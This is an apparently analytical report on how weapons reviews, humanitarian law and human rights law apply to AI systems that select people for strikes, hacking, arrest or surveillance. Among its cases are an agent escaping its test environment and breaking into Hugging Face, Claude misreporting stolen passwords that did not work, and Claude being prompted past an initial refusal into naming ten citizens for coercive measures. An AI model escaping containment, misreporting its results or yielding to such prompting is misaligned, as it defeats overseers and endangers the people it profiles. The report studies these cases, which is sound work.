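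Reviews are also difficult because the software can change afterwards. Companies increasingly supply AI as a service and retrain it while armies are using it. Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, means and methods, and lawyers disagree about when a change makes an old system new. Buchan would require another review after a material change, such as modifying a defensive cyber program so that it pursues attackers into their own networks, but not after making a drone lighter to save fuel. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS similarly asked states to review changes that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Britain's test was stricter and required a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

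What counts as a change matters for a system like Lavender, whose cut-off score officers reportedly lowered to find more targets. The lower cut-off seems material under any of these tests because it exposed more people to attack on weaker evidence, even if the program itself stayed the same.

A system's purpose can also change over time. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) cites Project Maven, an American program that began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. A lawyer who had approved it for analysing video would not have examined the questions that targeting raises.

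The third difficulty Goussac and Liivoja identify is reliability. AI can be opaque, so nobody can say why it produced a result. It can be brittle, performing badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. Enemies can also tamper with it. Buchan describes someone altering the appearance of a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle.

Buchan adds that if nobody can explain a good test record, compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". This goes a little too far, because a large, random test under realistic conditions is good evidence even if nobody understands the program. But the lack of an explanation becomes dangerous when conditions change. For example, the commander of Unit 8200 listed frequent changes of phone as one sign of a militant. That might work in peacetime, but bombing makes many civilians change phones too. A reviewer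 who doesn't know that the program relies on this sign can't predict that it will start flagging displaced families.

Suppliers often hold the evidence a review needs, and they may withhold test data to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. The government may also have few reviewers who could interpret the data. Under the ICRC's guide, a state should obtain all the relevant data before it buys a weapon and should not rely on the seller's opinion that the weapon is lawful. Governments have the most leverage before the purchase because they can still refuse to sign. Testing is expensive, so *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews*, a 2015 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recommended that states share information and methods to reduce the cost.

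Some of the UN experts' work addresses these problems. The draft that the ICRC endorsed in August 2026 called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for adequately predictable and reliable identification and selection of targets. These provisions concern only lethal autonomous weapons, so they would not cover a program that produces a list for an officer. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations based on contributions from 49 specialists, also covers decision-support systems. It advises developers to set limits on a system's use early and to stay in contact with users throughout the system's life. This would give a reviewer a better chance of learning that officers had found a new use for the system.

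### Whether software that only recommends targets needs a review

The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", which leaves room to argue that a program for ranking people is none of them.

Buchan thinks that Lavender, Where's Daddy? and The Gospel are means of warfare because they help people find targets, even if people take the final decision. The definition he uses covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. It excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The British procedure similarly requires legal review of software for processing target data. Under that wording, Lavender would need a review even if it were only the cross-referencing database that the IDF says it is.

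The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A US Army regulation from 1979 counts a component as part of a weapon system only if it directly injures people or damages property, and a program that ranks people does neither.

One argument for a narrow scope is that almost anything can contribute to an attack. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, although the battery could fire without it. Earlier UN drafts would have excluded the station because they described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. The version the experts adopted in September 2026 refers instead to weapons and technological components "operating together". Sari warns that states might now have to review sensors and software merely because they can feed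 data to an autonomous weapon, and he finds it unclear whether governments intended this. He doesn't think the broad scope is necessarily a flaw.

On that reading, the program that produced the 500 names could become part of an autonomous weapon when someone connects it to armed drones, even though its code stays the same.

Some writers would set aside the question of what counts as a weapon. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) calls for a review of "technologies of warfare" instead of weapons. In their article for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja recommend asking whether international law regulates any of the functions a system performs. This is a better test than whether the system hurts anyone directly. The law regulates how an attacker verifies a target, and a program that nominates people for attack contributes to that verification, while a weather station generally does not. But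 the United States reviews weapons only as a matter of policy, so it also chooses what to review. These arguments do not oblige it to review ranking software unless it accepts the duty that others find in Common Article 1.

### Could Lavender have passed?

Assaad and Dorsey write that Lavender and The Gospel "could, in principle, satisfy the formal criteria" of a review. They see the problem more in how the army used the systems, especially the speed and volume at which the systems produced targets, than in their design or initial assessment.

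No treaty bans similarity scores. The army could have submitted Lavender as a tool that suggests names for analysts to investigate, as the army's directives describe it, and a reasonable lawyer might have approved it. A lawyer reviewing it before the war would not have known that the army would later let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking them.

But a reviewer can't fully separate a system from its use, because Article 36 also covers methods of warfare. The ICRC's guide says that a reviewer cannot assess a weapon without considering how forces will use it. If the army did make it standard practice to adopt the lists unexamined, that had become the system's normal use rather than misuse by a few careless officers, and the change called for another review. A lawyer who learned of the 20-second checks, the 10% error rate and the plan to bomb people at home would have had good grounds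 to refuse approval, or at least to impose strict conditions.

Buchan suggests conditions that a review of Where's Daddy? might set. Because the program is meant to find people in their houses, the review should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian deaths and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. It should also require commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present, or using a more precise or less destructive weapon. He does not argue that the review should have rejected the program.

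Some of Lavender's reported faults were in its design. Assaad and Dorsey attribute part of the civilian harm in Gaza to technical inaccuracy, which fits poorly with their view that the main problem was how the technology was used. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers, and if it used positive-unlabelled learning, its developers had no confirmed civilians to test it on. A reviewer who examined the targeting mechanism's accuracy, as the ICRC recommends, could have found both faults. However, Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, so a lenient reviewer could still have approved the system.

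A review could therefore have approved Lavender as a source of leads, but it should have rejected the procedure that the officers described. If Israel reviewed either of them, it has not published the result. Even a strict review would have protected people only if commanders had followed it. Goussac and Liivoja describe the outcome of a review as, in effect, legal advice, and they stress that reviewers apply existing law as their own state interprets it. A reviewer can't settle how much human involvement the law should require, the question governments failed to resolve in Geneva.

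### Putting the 500 names through a review

Suppose the agency wants to send its list of 500 phone users to the strike cell during an armed conflict. The reviewer should describe the item as the program, the cut-off, the list and the officer who has eight hours to clear it. No specific ban applies. Whether the strike cell can direct attacks at lawful targets depends on how many of the 500 are fighters and whether officers can tell which ones. The usual steps only require the reviewer to ask for evidence of accuracy, but that request should be much more specific for a system that selects people.

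The reviewer should first find out which population the program will search. Suppose the agency tested it in a province of one million people, 2,000 of whom belonged to the armed group, and 400 of the 500 people it selected were members. The agency then runs the program in another province of the same size, where only 200 people are members. If it again selects 500 people, at least 300 of them will be wrongly selected, even if it finds every member. The approval should therefore specify the province, and using the program in another one should require a new review.

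The reviewer also needs to know the precision in that province. Investigators could check a random sample of the list, using evidence the program didn't have. If they check 100 people and find that 80 belong to the group, the figure for the whole list is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%. They should also sample the top and bottom of the list separately. They might find that 95 of the first hundred names belong to the group but only 55 of the last hundred do. The reviewer might then let the agency send the first hundred names for further checks and reject the rest.

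Third, the reviewer should ask, for each protected group, whether anything in the program's data would reveal its members. Phone records show calls and locations, but not that a fighter has surrendered or is lying wounded, and they may not distinguish a medic from the fighters he treats. If the data would not reveal a group's members, the approval should specify who must check for that protected status, and when.

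The agency can test part of this before any attack. It could identify 200 medical workers among the million people and count how many the program flags. The program flags one person in 2,000, so it would flag an average of 0.1 of these workers by chance. If it flags 12, it is flagging medical workers about 120 times as often as people in general. The agency could repeat the test with journalists, aid workers and landlords.

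The reviewer can also examine how quickly names reach the officers who approve them. If a proper check takes two hours, the list of 500 names needs 1,000 hours of work, or 125 officers each working an eight-hour shift. The reviewer could require the software to hold back each new name until an officer has recorded a decision on the previous one, with reasons. Ten officers would then check 40 names a day. A commander might object that fighters will escape in the meantime, and may sometimes be right. But the commander would have to ask for permission to check less, and someone would have to take responsibility for granting it.

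Given these answers, a careful reviewer would probably approve the program as a source of leads in the province where the agency tested it, at a fixed cut-off and with enough staff. The reviewer would refuse to let the strike cell treat the list as verified targets. A change to the cut-off, the training data or the definition of a member would require another review.

None of these conditions would apply if the agency sent the names to a police squad in peacetime, because Article 36 concerns only warfare. But according to Buchan, a state that develops surveillance software for its police must review it once the state decides it would be useful in an armed conflict. It is less clear whether the hacking unit's tools need a review, because only some governments regard code that deletes data or disables a network as a weapon.

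## What changes when the target is hacked instead of attacked with a weapon?

Most wartime duties to check a target no longer apply, because they cover attacks, and breaking into a phone to read its messages is usually not legally an attack. If the hacking unit received the 500 names during a war, it could break into all 500 phones, and humanitarian law would not require it to verify that any of the owners belonged to the armed group. Human rights law would still protect the owners' privacy.

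Hacking can also change when the target is chosen. A strike cell has to choose a person before it fires, but hackers can break into many devices first and use what they find to decide whom to pursue.

### How software picks the victims of a hack

Commercial spyware usually starts from a particular phone: a government customer of a product such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, supplies a phone number, and the software breaks into that phone. Somebody chooses the target earlier, by putting the number on a list, and AI can now do much of the choosing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform, built using the company's Claude model, that its investigators linked to a surveillance vendor called S2T. The operators gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts, and Claude returned each writer's location, demographic group and political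 leanings, with confidence ratings. A leaked S2T brochure, reported by journalists in 2023, described later stages that included breaking into people's devices. Anthropic banned the account while the platform was still a pilot and found no evidence that anyone had used those later stages against real people.

Hackers can also compromise a network or website that their targets are likely to use. A group that Anthropic connects to Russian state espionage compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels, then tried to trick guests into installing malware. By combining hotel records with data from guests' devices, the hackers narrowed their search to people associated with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. A French-speaking hacktivist planted a script on a news outlet's website that recorded technical details of thousands of visitors' browsers while the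 hacktivist looked for the outlet's editorial staff.

The first stage of such an operation can be very imprecise. If 5,000 people loaded the script and 50 of them worked for the outlet, 99% of the people it recorded were bystanders. The hacker has little reason to care, because recording each extra visitor takes almost no effort or money, and most of them will never know it happened.

AI can also research people and suggest whom to pursue. An Iranian security unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The operator of another campaign, which Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur military units. Claude scored how approachable these potential informants were and profiled them for weaknesses, such as debt or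 separation from their families, that could have contributed to their being targeted.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. An officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier on its user. The platform also flags people who use encryption and infers secret meetings, so it can suggest people no officer had thought of. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the dossier component to work without one.

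### How much of the choice is the machine's

People have mostly chosen the victims themselves, even where AI did nearly everything else. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers who chose about 30 organisations as targets, left an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work to Claude, and broke into a handful of them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, mainly to approve the break-in.

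The hackers chose the organisation, but once Claude was inside, it did much of the work of choosing which people's data mattered. It searched databases for the accounts with the most access and sorted the stolen information by intelligence value. A person then approved what to take.

In its 2026 report, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in selecting targets, including in operations where AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) ran for days with little supervision. The company sees only how its own models are used and published its most notable cases, so readers can't tell from its reports how common this is.

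The public register *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a person in the other 197. Autonomous and semi-autonomous attacks together made up 13 of the 80 attacks in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. But the register's grades reflect how much of the attack AI carried out, not who chose the victim, and it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up.

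In November 2026 Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack without a human at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitors security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes and exploits it automatically. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The victims were organisations, not individual people, and were probably hit largely because their websites had not yet installed an update, though a person may have told the system to look in France.

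An accident in July 2026 came closer to an AI system choosing its own target. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that an agent built on OpenAI models escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, going far beyond what the researchers intended.

Errors in choosing people are also harder to notice than errors in breaking into computers. During the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, but a hacker discovers that immediately by trying them. If Claude wrongly reports that a woman in Syria has doubts about her cause, the operator may approach her and mistake her refusal for caution.

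### What counts as a cyber attack

Under Additional Protocol I, attacks are "acts of violence against the adversary", and defensive operations count as well as offensive ones. The duties to verify a target and to cancel a mistaken attack apply to operations that meet this definition. Copying messages from a phone injures nobody and breaks nothing, so it is not an attack. Governments disagree about whether operations that do damage without physical harm count as attacks.

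On the narrow view, a cyber operation is an attack only if it can be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 expert study of how existing international law applies to cyber operations, starts from this view. Most of its experts would also include operations that stop a device from working until physical parts are replaced. On the wider view, disabling a network or deleting data can also be an attack. Buchan cites position papers from Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand in support of the wider view.

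Suppose the hacking unit breaks into a fighter's phone. Reading his messages or turning on the microphone is not an attack under either view. Erasing the phone is an attack only under the wider view. Using the phone to tamper with his insulin pump is an attack under both views if he dies. The unit's duty to check whose phone it has broken into therefore depends on what it does next and, if it erases the phone, on which view its government holds.

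The wider definition of an attack seems better suited to how people live now. Under the narrow one, an army could delete a city's pension records and say it had attacked nothing. But a very wide definition would also cover minor disruption that is more like jamming a radio than bombing a building.

Neither view covers spying, and for good reason. Armies are supposed to verify their targets, which requires gathering intelligence. If each interception counted as an attack, an army would have to establish that someone was a fighter before it could collect the evidence for it. Article 57(1) of the protocol does require "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, but it doesn't specify how sure a hacking unit must be about a phone's owner.

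When a cyber operation counts as an attack, the dispute over human judgement applies to it too. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a person to perform it, and he extends this to autonomous cyber capabilities. He thinks machines may one day do that analysis at least as well as people. The ICRC, in a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, says that the design and use of AI in cyber weapons and decision-support systems must enable combatants to make these judgements. Jensen would therefore judge malware that chooses which phones to destroy by whether it can tell fighters' phones from civilians' phones reliably enough, while the ICRC would judge it by whether it leaves a soldier able to decide.

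### When a hack leads to a strike

Suppose a hacking unit learns from a fighter's phone that he will spend the night at a farmhouse, and passes this on to the strike cell. The hack is still espionage, but the strike is an attack, and the people who plan it have all the usual duties to verify the target. If an AI agent extracted the location from thousands of messages, the planners need to see the original messages, because the agent may have misread them or invented the location.

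Spyware that an army uses to find people for strikes would need a weapons review under Buchan's test for means of warfare, even though reading a phone is not an attack.

The hacker may also become a lawful target if the hack counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) explain in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that, under the Red Cross guidance of 2009, everyone with a role in a particular drone strike takes a direct part, including those who collect the data. A civilian contractor who hacks a fighter's phone to locate him for that night's strike would probably be taking a direct part, so the enemy could attack her while she does it. A contractor who adds phone data to a general intelligence archive remains protected because she only builds up the army's capacity. A system that continuously turns hacked data into a ranked list of targets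 falls between these cases, and its operators may not know whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

### How states review cyber weapons

Under Rule 110 of the Tallinn Manual, states must make sure that their cyber weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. Reviewing these weapons differs from reviewing a missile, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), because developers often tailor a cyber tool to one operation and keep modifying it, sometimes during the fighting. The manual therefore calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects the same.

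AI makes the distinction between minor and significant changes harder to apply. The Russian hackers in the hotel case had agents that automatically rebuilt their malware whenever a security product detected it. If an army did this, a lawyer could reasonably treat each rebuild as minor, because the effect on the victim would not change. But a change to the criteria for choosing victims should count as significant, because it can expose an entirely new group of people even if the code that breaks into their devices stays the same.

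Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning and combines the review with the duty to take precautions. Most of the Tallinn experts accepted that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command can replace a formal review. This is an advantage when software selects people, because the lawyer can examine the actual list and the population it came from, whereas someone reviewing a product before purchase has to guess how the army will use it.

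The disadvantage is that the adviser has less time and serves the commander who wants the operation. Buchan also doubts that commanders and their advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to assess complex AI, or access to people who do. It would be safer to have specialists test the software first and then have an adviser check each list.

According to the Lieber Institute article, weapons reviews exclude cyber tools intended for use below the threshold of armed conflict, where much state hacking takes place. A police force could buy a program that picks dissidents' phones to hack, and no weapons reviewer would check how often it was wrong. An army that later acquired the program for use in a conflict should review it then.

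Even in wartime, a tool's effects can determine whether anyone examines how its victims are chosen. According to the article, a cyber tool designed to target everyone who uses a website, combatant or not, counts as indiscriminate, so malware that destroyed every visitor's phone would fail a review. Malware that copied every visitor's messages would reach the same bystanders, but it might not need a review if the army used it only for general intelligence.

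Moving a system from civilian to military use can also remove safeguards. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the limits on biometric AI in the European Union's AI Act do not apply to military or defence purposes. The campaign group's example is Clearview AI, which built a face recognition system from images it collected online and reportedly offers it to armed forces. A weapons review, if the state conducted one, would have to take the place of those limits.

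### Civilian hackers and AI agents

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister called for volunteers to join an "IT Army". Its Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Under the 2009 guidance, the enemy may attack such a volunteer only if the volunteer's act meets three conditions. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause that harm directly, and have the purpose of supporting one side against the other. Saito and colleagues argue that AI agents undermine the second condition, that the act cause the harm directly.

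An act causes harm directly if it does so in one causal step, or if it is an integral part of "a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that does so. A volunteer who writes an attack program with an AI model's help and then launches it meets the first test. So does a volunteer who uses an AI agent but approves each of its steps.

In the difficult case, a volunteer tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then walks away. Over the next hours or days, the agents decide which machines to break into, how and when. Saito and colleagues argue that the harm is many steps away from anything he did. He also isn't part of a coordinated operation, because nobody else is involved. By default, the guidance would treat him like someone who designs or finances weapons, so he would keep his protection even though he deliberately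 set out to damage a military target.

An obvious objection is that the guidance already treats laying a mine as direct participation, although the person who lays it may be far away when it explodes. Saito and colleagues answer that a mine, or an ordinary computer worm, carries out decisions its user built into it, while the agents make new ones. They propose a scale for how much the person decided at the start:

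| Level | What the person specifies | What the system chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing important |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The particular technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A class or range of targets | Particular targets within it, and the method |
| 5 | Only an objective | Targets, methods and execution |

They think the existing test works at levels 1 and 2, is contested but still usable at levels 3 and 4, and fails at level 5. The scale is useful for describing any system that selects targets, because it separates what the user decided from what the software can do. The same agent can operate at level 1 for one user and level 5 for another.

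The legal argument is less convincing. Saito and colleagues place the volunteer at level 5, but he named the logistics provider, which sounds more like their level 4, and they say the test can still work at that level. Their reasoning would also protect a civilian who launched an autonomous drone with instructions to find and kill soldiers, since the drone would choose the victims after the launch. Few armies would accept that, and a court would probably treat the launch as the harmful step. Saito and colleagues say the result conflicts with the guidance's purpose, so their case is better read as a reason to update the wording.

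Their argument about time is stronger. A civilian can be a lawful target only "for such time as" he takes a direct part in hostilities. If the agents run for three days while the volunteer sleeps and goes to work, he might be a lawful target throughout, and the enemy could kill him at home. Or his participation might end when he starts the agents, and the enemy could almost never respond in time. The Tallinn experts could not agree on a similar question about people who carry out repeated cyber operations.

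Anyone selecting hackers as targets would also have trouble finding the right ones. The best evidence of what a volunteer told his agents is probably on his own computer. Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting agents could log how much each user specified, but they concede that hacktivists can run the software on their own hardware. From outside, his computer may look the same as a pensioner's computer that hackers have taken over to relay their traffic. The presumption of civilian status would apply to its owner too.

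### Controls on spyware

Governments control spyware mainly by restricting exports. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, added equipment and software for operating intrusion tools to its control list. European Union rules from 2021 also require a licence to export unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities tell the exporter that a customer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The United States put NSO Group on a trade blacklist in November 2021. Officials applying these rules consider the product, the buyer and the likely use, but they don't test how the buyer decides which phones to hack.

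In 2024, Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial hacking tools. The talks led to a voluntary code of practice for governments in April 2025, based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. The precision principle comes closest to a rule about selecting people, because it concerns avoiding unintended or unlawful consequences, but the code sets no standard of accuracy for a list of targets.

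In the best-known court case, WhatsApp sued NSO Group for hacking about 1,400 users. A US federal judge found the company liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. In October 2025 the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The case concerned unauthorised access and breach of WhatsApp's terms, so NSO could have lost even if all the targeted users had been terrorists.

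Export rules would also have done little about the Malian platform. The consultant who built it was probably based in the capital, Bamako, and needed only a subscription to an AI model. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept working because it runs on local models.

The AI developer's own safeguards sometimes blocked requests to single out people. Claude refused to name individuals as militants for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that wanted the security forces to act against them. It also refused a Chinese request for a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many requests to build surveillance software that the units could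 use to profile people themselves.

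## Which rules apply outside armed conflict, and are they stricter?

Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs what a state may do to the people an AI system selects, and it is much stricter about killing than humanitarian law is. Police may not kill a man for belonging to an armed group, even if the system that selected him makes no mistakes. They may arrest him, but only on grounds that concern him personally, and they need a legal basis and a good reason even to watch him. Humanitarian law is more demanding in one respect, because it sets out in some detail what planners must check before they attack, while human rights law leaves most such procedures to each country.

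### When police may kill

The central rule is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which forbids states to take life "arbitrarily". The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the treaty, interprets this rule in *General comment No. 36* (2019). Courts often follow the committee's interpretation, although it does not bind governments.

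In the committee's view, a killing can be arbitrary even if national law allows it. Police may kill intentionally only if strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. They may not use lethal force to stop an escaping prisoner who poses no serious and imminent threat to anyone. The right to life still applies during war and any other emergency.

According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

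Suppose the police squad with the 500 names finds one of the men asleep in his flat, and he does fight for the armed group. The officers may not shoot him, although an army at war with the group could lawfully attack him in his sleep. If he wakes up and aims a gun at the officers, they may shoot him, provided nothing less would stop him. His score doesn't affect whether they may shoot in either case.

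Better technology could make an otherwise unlawful wartime attack lawful by raising a list's precision from 50% to 99%, but in peacetime even 100% precision would not justify a killing, because membership is not a ground for killing anyone. A system that predicted violence instead of membership would come closer to justifying lethal force, but the violence would have to be imminent, and officers would still have to try a warning or an arrest if either might work.

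Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not meet these tests because they would misread people's intentions, lack the judgement to choose the right amount of force, and be unable to calm someone down. This seems too confident about future systems, since AI is improving quickly and police officers misread people too. The group also argues that a frightened person may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, which may mistake the fear for a threat. This point is harder to answer, and researchers would struggle to test for it, because volunteers in a trial would know the machine was not going to shoot them.

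The committee did not call for an outright ban on autonomous weapons. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024) point out in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* that it regards these weapons as lawful to the extent that states can use them in accordance with the right to life. The committee was stricter about protests, saying in a 2020 comment quoted by Human Rights Watch that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

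*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a Geneva Academy study, bases the required level of human control on the type of operation. In combat, Brehm would accept frequent, periodic control over each attack. Everywhere else, she would require a person to be actively and personally engaged each time a weapon uses force. She reasons that humanitarian law sometimes allows force against a whole category of people, whereas human rights law requires a decision about each individual.

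Police have killed with a robot at least once, in Texas in 2016, but officers controlled it remotely. San Francisco's police department later proposed allowing remote-controlled lethal robots in extreme circumstances. Gomes Beirão and Wouters think police could eventually turn to autonomous robots to respond faster, perhaps starting with "less-lethal" weapons such as tasers, which can also kill.

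### Arrest and detention

Article 9 of the covenant prohibits arbitrary arrest and detention. It also requires police to tell people why they are arresting them, and to promptly bring anyone they hold on a criminal charge before a judge. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may arrest someone on "reasonable suspicion" of an offence. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this as requiring facts that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence.

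In a 1990 case from Northern Ireland, the British government defended two arrests by citing the suspects' terrorism convictions from about seven years earlier and intelligence it would not disclose. The court held that the old convictions alone were not enough. This is a demanding precedent for software scores, because the convictions at least concerned what the suspects had done themselves, while the landlord in the earlier example is on the list only because her calls resemble other people's.

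In a report on counter-terrorism technologies, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur (an independent expert) on human rights in counter-terrorism, urged states not to base suspicion solely on AI predictions (JURIST, *UN concerned about human rights violations committed through use of counter-terrorism technologies*, 2023).

One reason the grounds have to concern the individual is that a suspect can contest evidence about her own conduct. This applies even though all evidence is uncertain and a program that is right nine times out of ten may be more reliable than many informers. If an informer says the landlord hid weapons, officers can search the house, and she can show that she was abroad at the time. If a program flags her for calling the same numbers as militants, she has nothing to disprove, because she did call them. She could also be arrested again next month because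 of the same pattern, however lawfully she behaves. Neither point rules out using a score as a lead, and a score could even contribute to reasonable suspicion once officers have found other evidence that supports it.

### Surveillance

States need less justification to watch someone than to arrest them, but Article 17 of the covenant still prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. A state needs a law that authorises the surveillance, a legitimate aim that it cannot achieve less intrusively, and a benefit that outweighs the intrusion. Software that selects people usually intrudes on the privacy of everyone whose data it searches, and then more deeply on the privacy of the people it flags.

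If only 50 of the million phone users belonged to the armed group, the agency searched the records of 20,000 people for each member among them. Investigators could instead have started with the 2,000 phones that were near one of the group's attacks. If that would have worked as well, searching the other 998,000 was unnecessary.

The European Court of Human Rights allows states to intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at every stage, although Human Rights Watch believes that mass surveillance always fails the tests of necessity and proportionality. The court accepted bulk interception in a 2021 case that the campaign group Big Brother Watch and others brought against Britain. It still ruled against Britain's system, partly because analysts did not need prior internal authorisation to search the material using an individual's email address or similar identifier. A state that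 may lawfully intercept messages in bulk therefore needs a further safeguard before it searches them for a particular person's.

Ben Saul, who succeeded Ní Aoláin as special rapporteur, launched a position paper on AI in counter-terrorism in October 2025. Just Security reported that he used it to criticise the Security Council for urging states to adopt new technologies "without paying sufficient regard to the human rights risks". The United Nations' *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a note for an event about the paper, lists rights that AI systems could violate, from privacy and free expression to liberty and life. It also warns that many of the systems are still in development and that companies with a stake in AI may overstate the benefits. A state can hardly show that an intrusion is necessary if it does not know whether the system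 works. Privacy International welcomed the paper and warned that these tools can wrongly flag people as threats.

### Comparing the rules

Most wartime rules on selecting people have a rough equivalent in human rights law, but the paired rules differ more than their names suggest.

| Humanitarian law | Nearest rule in human rights law | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Individualised suspicion | Distinction depends on a person's role in the fighting, suspicion on what the person has done or is about to do |
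| Presumption of civilian status | Presumption of innocence | The wartime presumption can stop an attack, but the peacetime one does not stop an arrest |
| Precautions in attack | Necessity | An army may attack a lawful target after taking feasible precautions, while police may not use force if something milder would work |
| Proportionality | Proportionality | The target's own life counts only in human rights law |
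| Permission to kill enemy fighters | None | Membership of a group never justifies a killing in peacetime |
| Permission to hold prisoners of war without charge until the fighting ends | Security detention, as a rare exception | Authorities must show that the individual is a serious threat, and must review the detention regularly |

The two presumptions, of civilian status in war and of innocence in policing, have the least in common. The wartime presumption requires a soldier to hold fire if he doubts whether a man is a fighter. The presumption of innocence concerns how courts and officials treat an accused person, so an officer who doubts whether a man is a robber may still arrest him on reasonable suspicion. The wartime presumption therefore restricts selection more. Police don't need a presumption about status before they shoot, because status can't justify shooting. They need good reasons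 to believe that the man is about to kill or seriously injure somebody.

Precautions and necessity are most alike in the planning of an operation. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an armed group that opposed British rule in Northern Ireland. Their superiors had told them that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. The car held no bomb, and none of the three had a weapon or a detonator. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 1995 that the soldiers had honestly believed their superiors, but it ruled against Britain by ten votes to nine because the authorities could have stopped the three at the border and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

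The committee cites this judgment in support of a duty to plan police operations to minimise the risk to life. The case also illustrates a risk of using scores to select people. When a system turns a probability into a name on an officer's screen, the officer may act on a guess as if it were a fact, as the soldiers in Gibraltar did.

The two kinds of proportionality cover different harms. If a bomb-maker is at home with his two children, an army at war with his group counts the expected harm to the children, but not his death, when it weighs an attack on him. Police have to count his life too. They could not bomb the house even if he were alone, because he is not threatening anyone at that moment.

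Outside armed conflict, the law has no equivalent of the permission to kill enemy fighters. In a war between states, a soldier who kills an enemy soldier has committed no crime if he followed the laws of war, so the enemy may hold him prisoner but may not try him for the killing. Police who shot a gang member dead merely for being in the gang would have committed murder.

Weapons reviews have a partial counterpart outside armed conflict. Under the general comment, states must consider the right to life when they develop, buy or use weapons, in peace as well as in war. They should also make sure that less-lethal weapons undergo strict independent testing. But these duties concern weapons, so they would not cover a program that gives police a list of people to arrest.

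### The US strikes on alleged drug boats

A government that wants to kill suspects has a strong reason to say there is an armed conflict, because so much depends on whether there is one. Since September 2025, US forces have been blowing up boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that officials say were smuggling drugs. The strikes had killed at least 248 people by 5 December 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

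There is no public evidence that AI selected any of these boats. The military command in charge of the strikes has used Palantir's Maven system, according to theiceman's Substack post *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*. But the Pentagon has not said whether it uses AI in the strikes. The case still shows how much a government can gain by reclassifying suspects as wartime enemies, whether a person or an AI system selects them.

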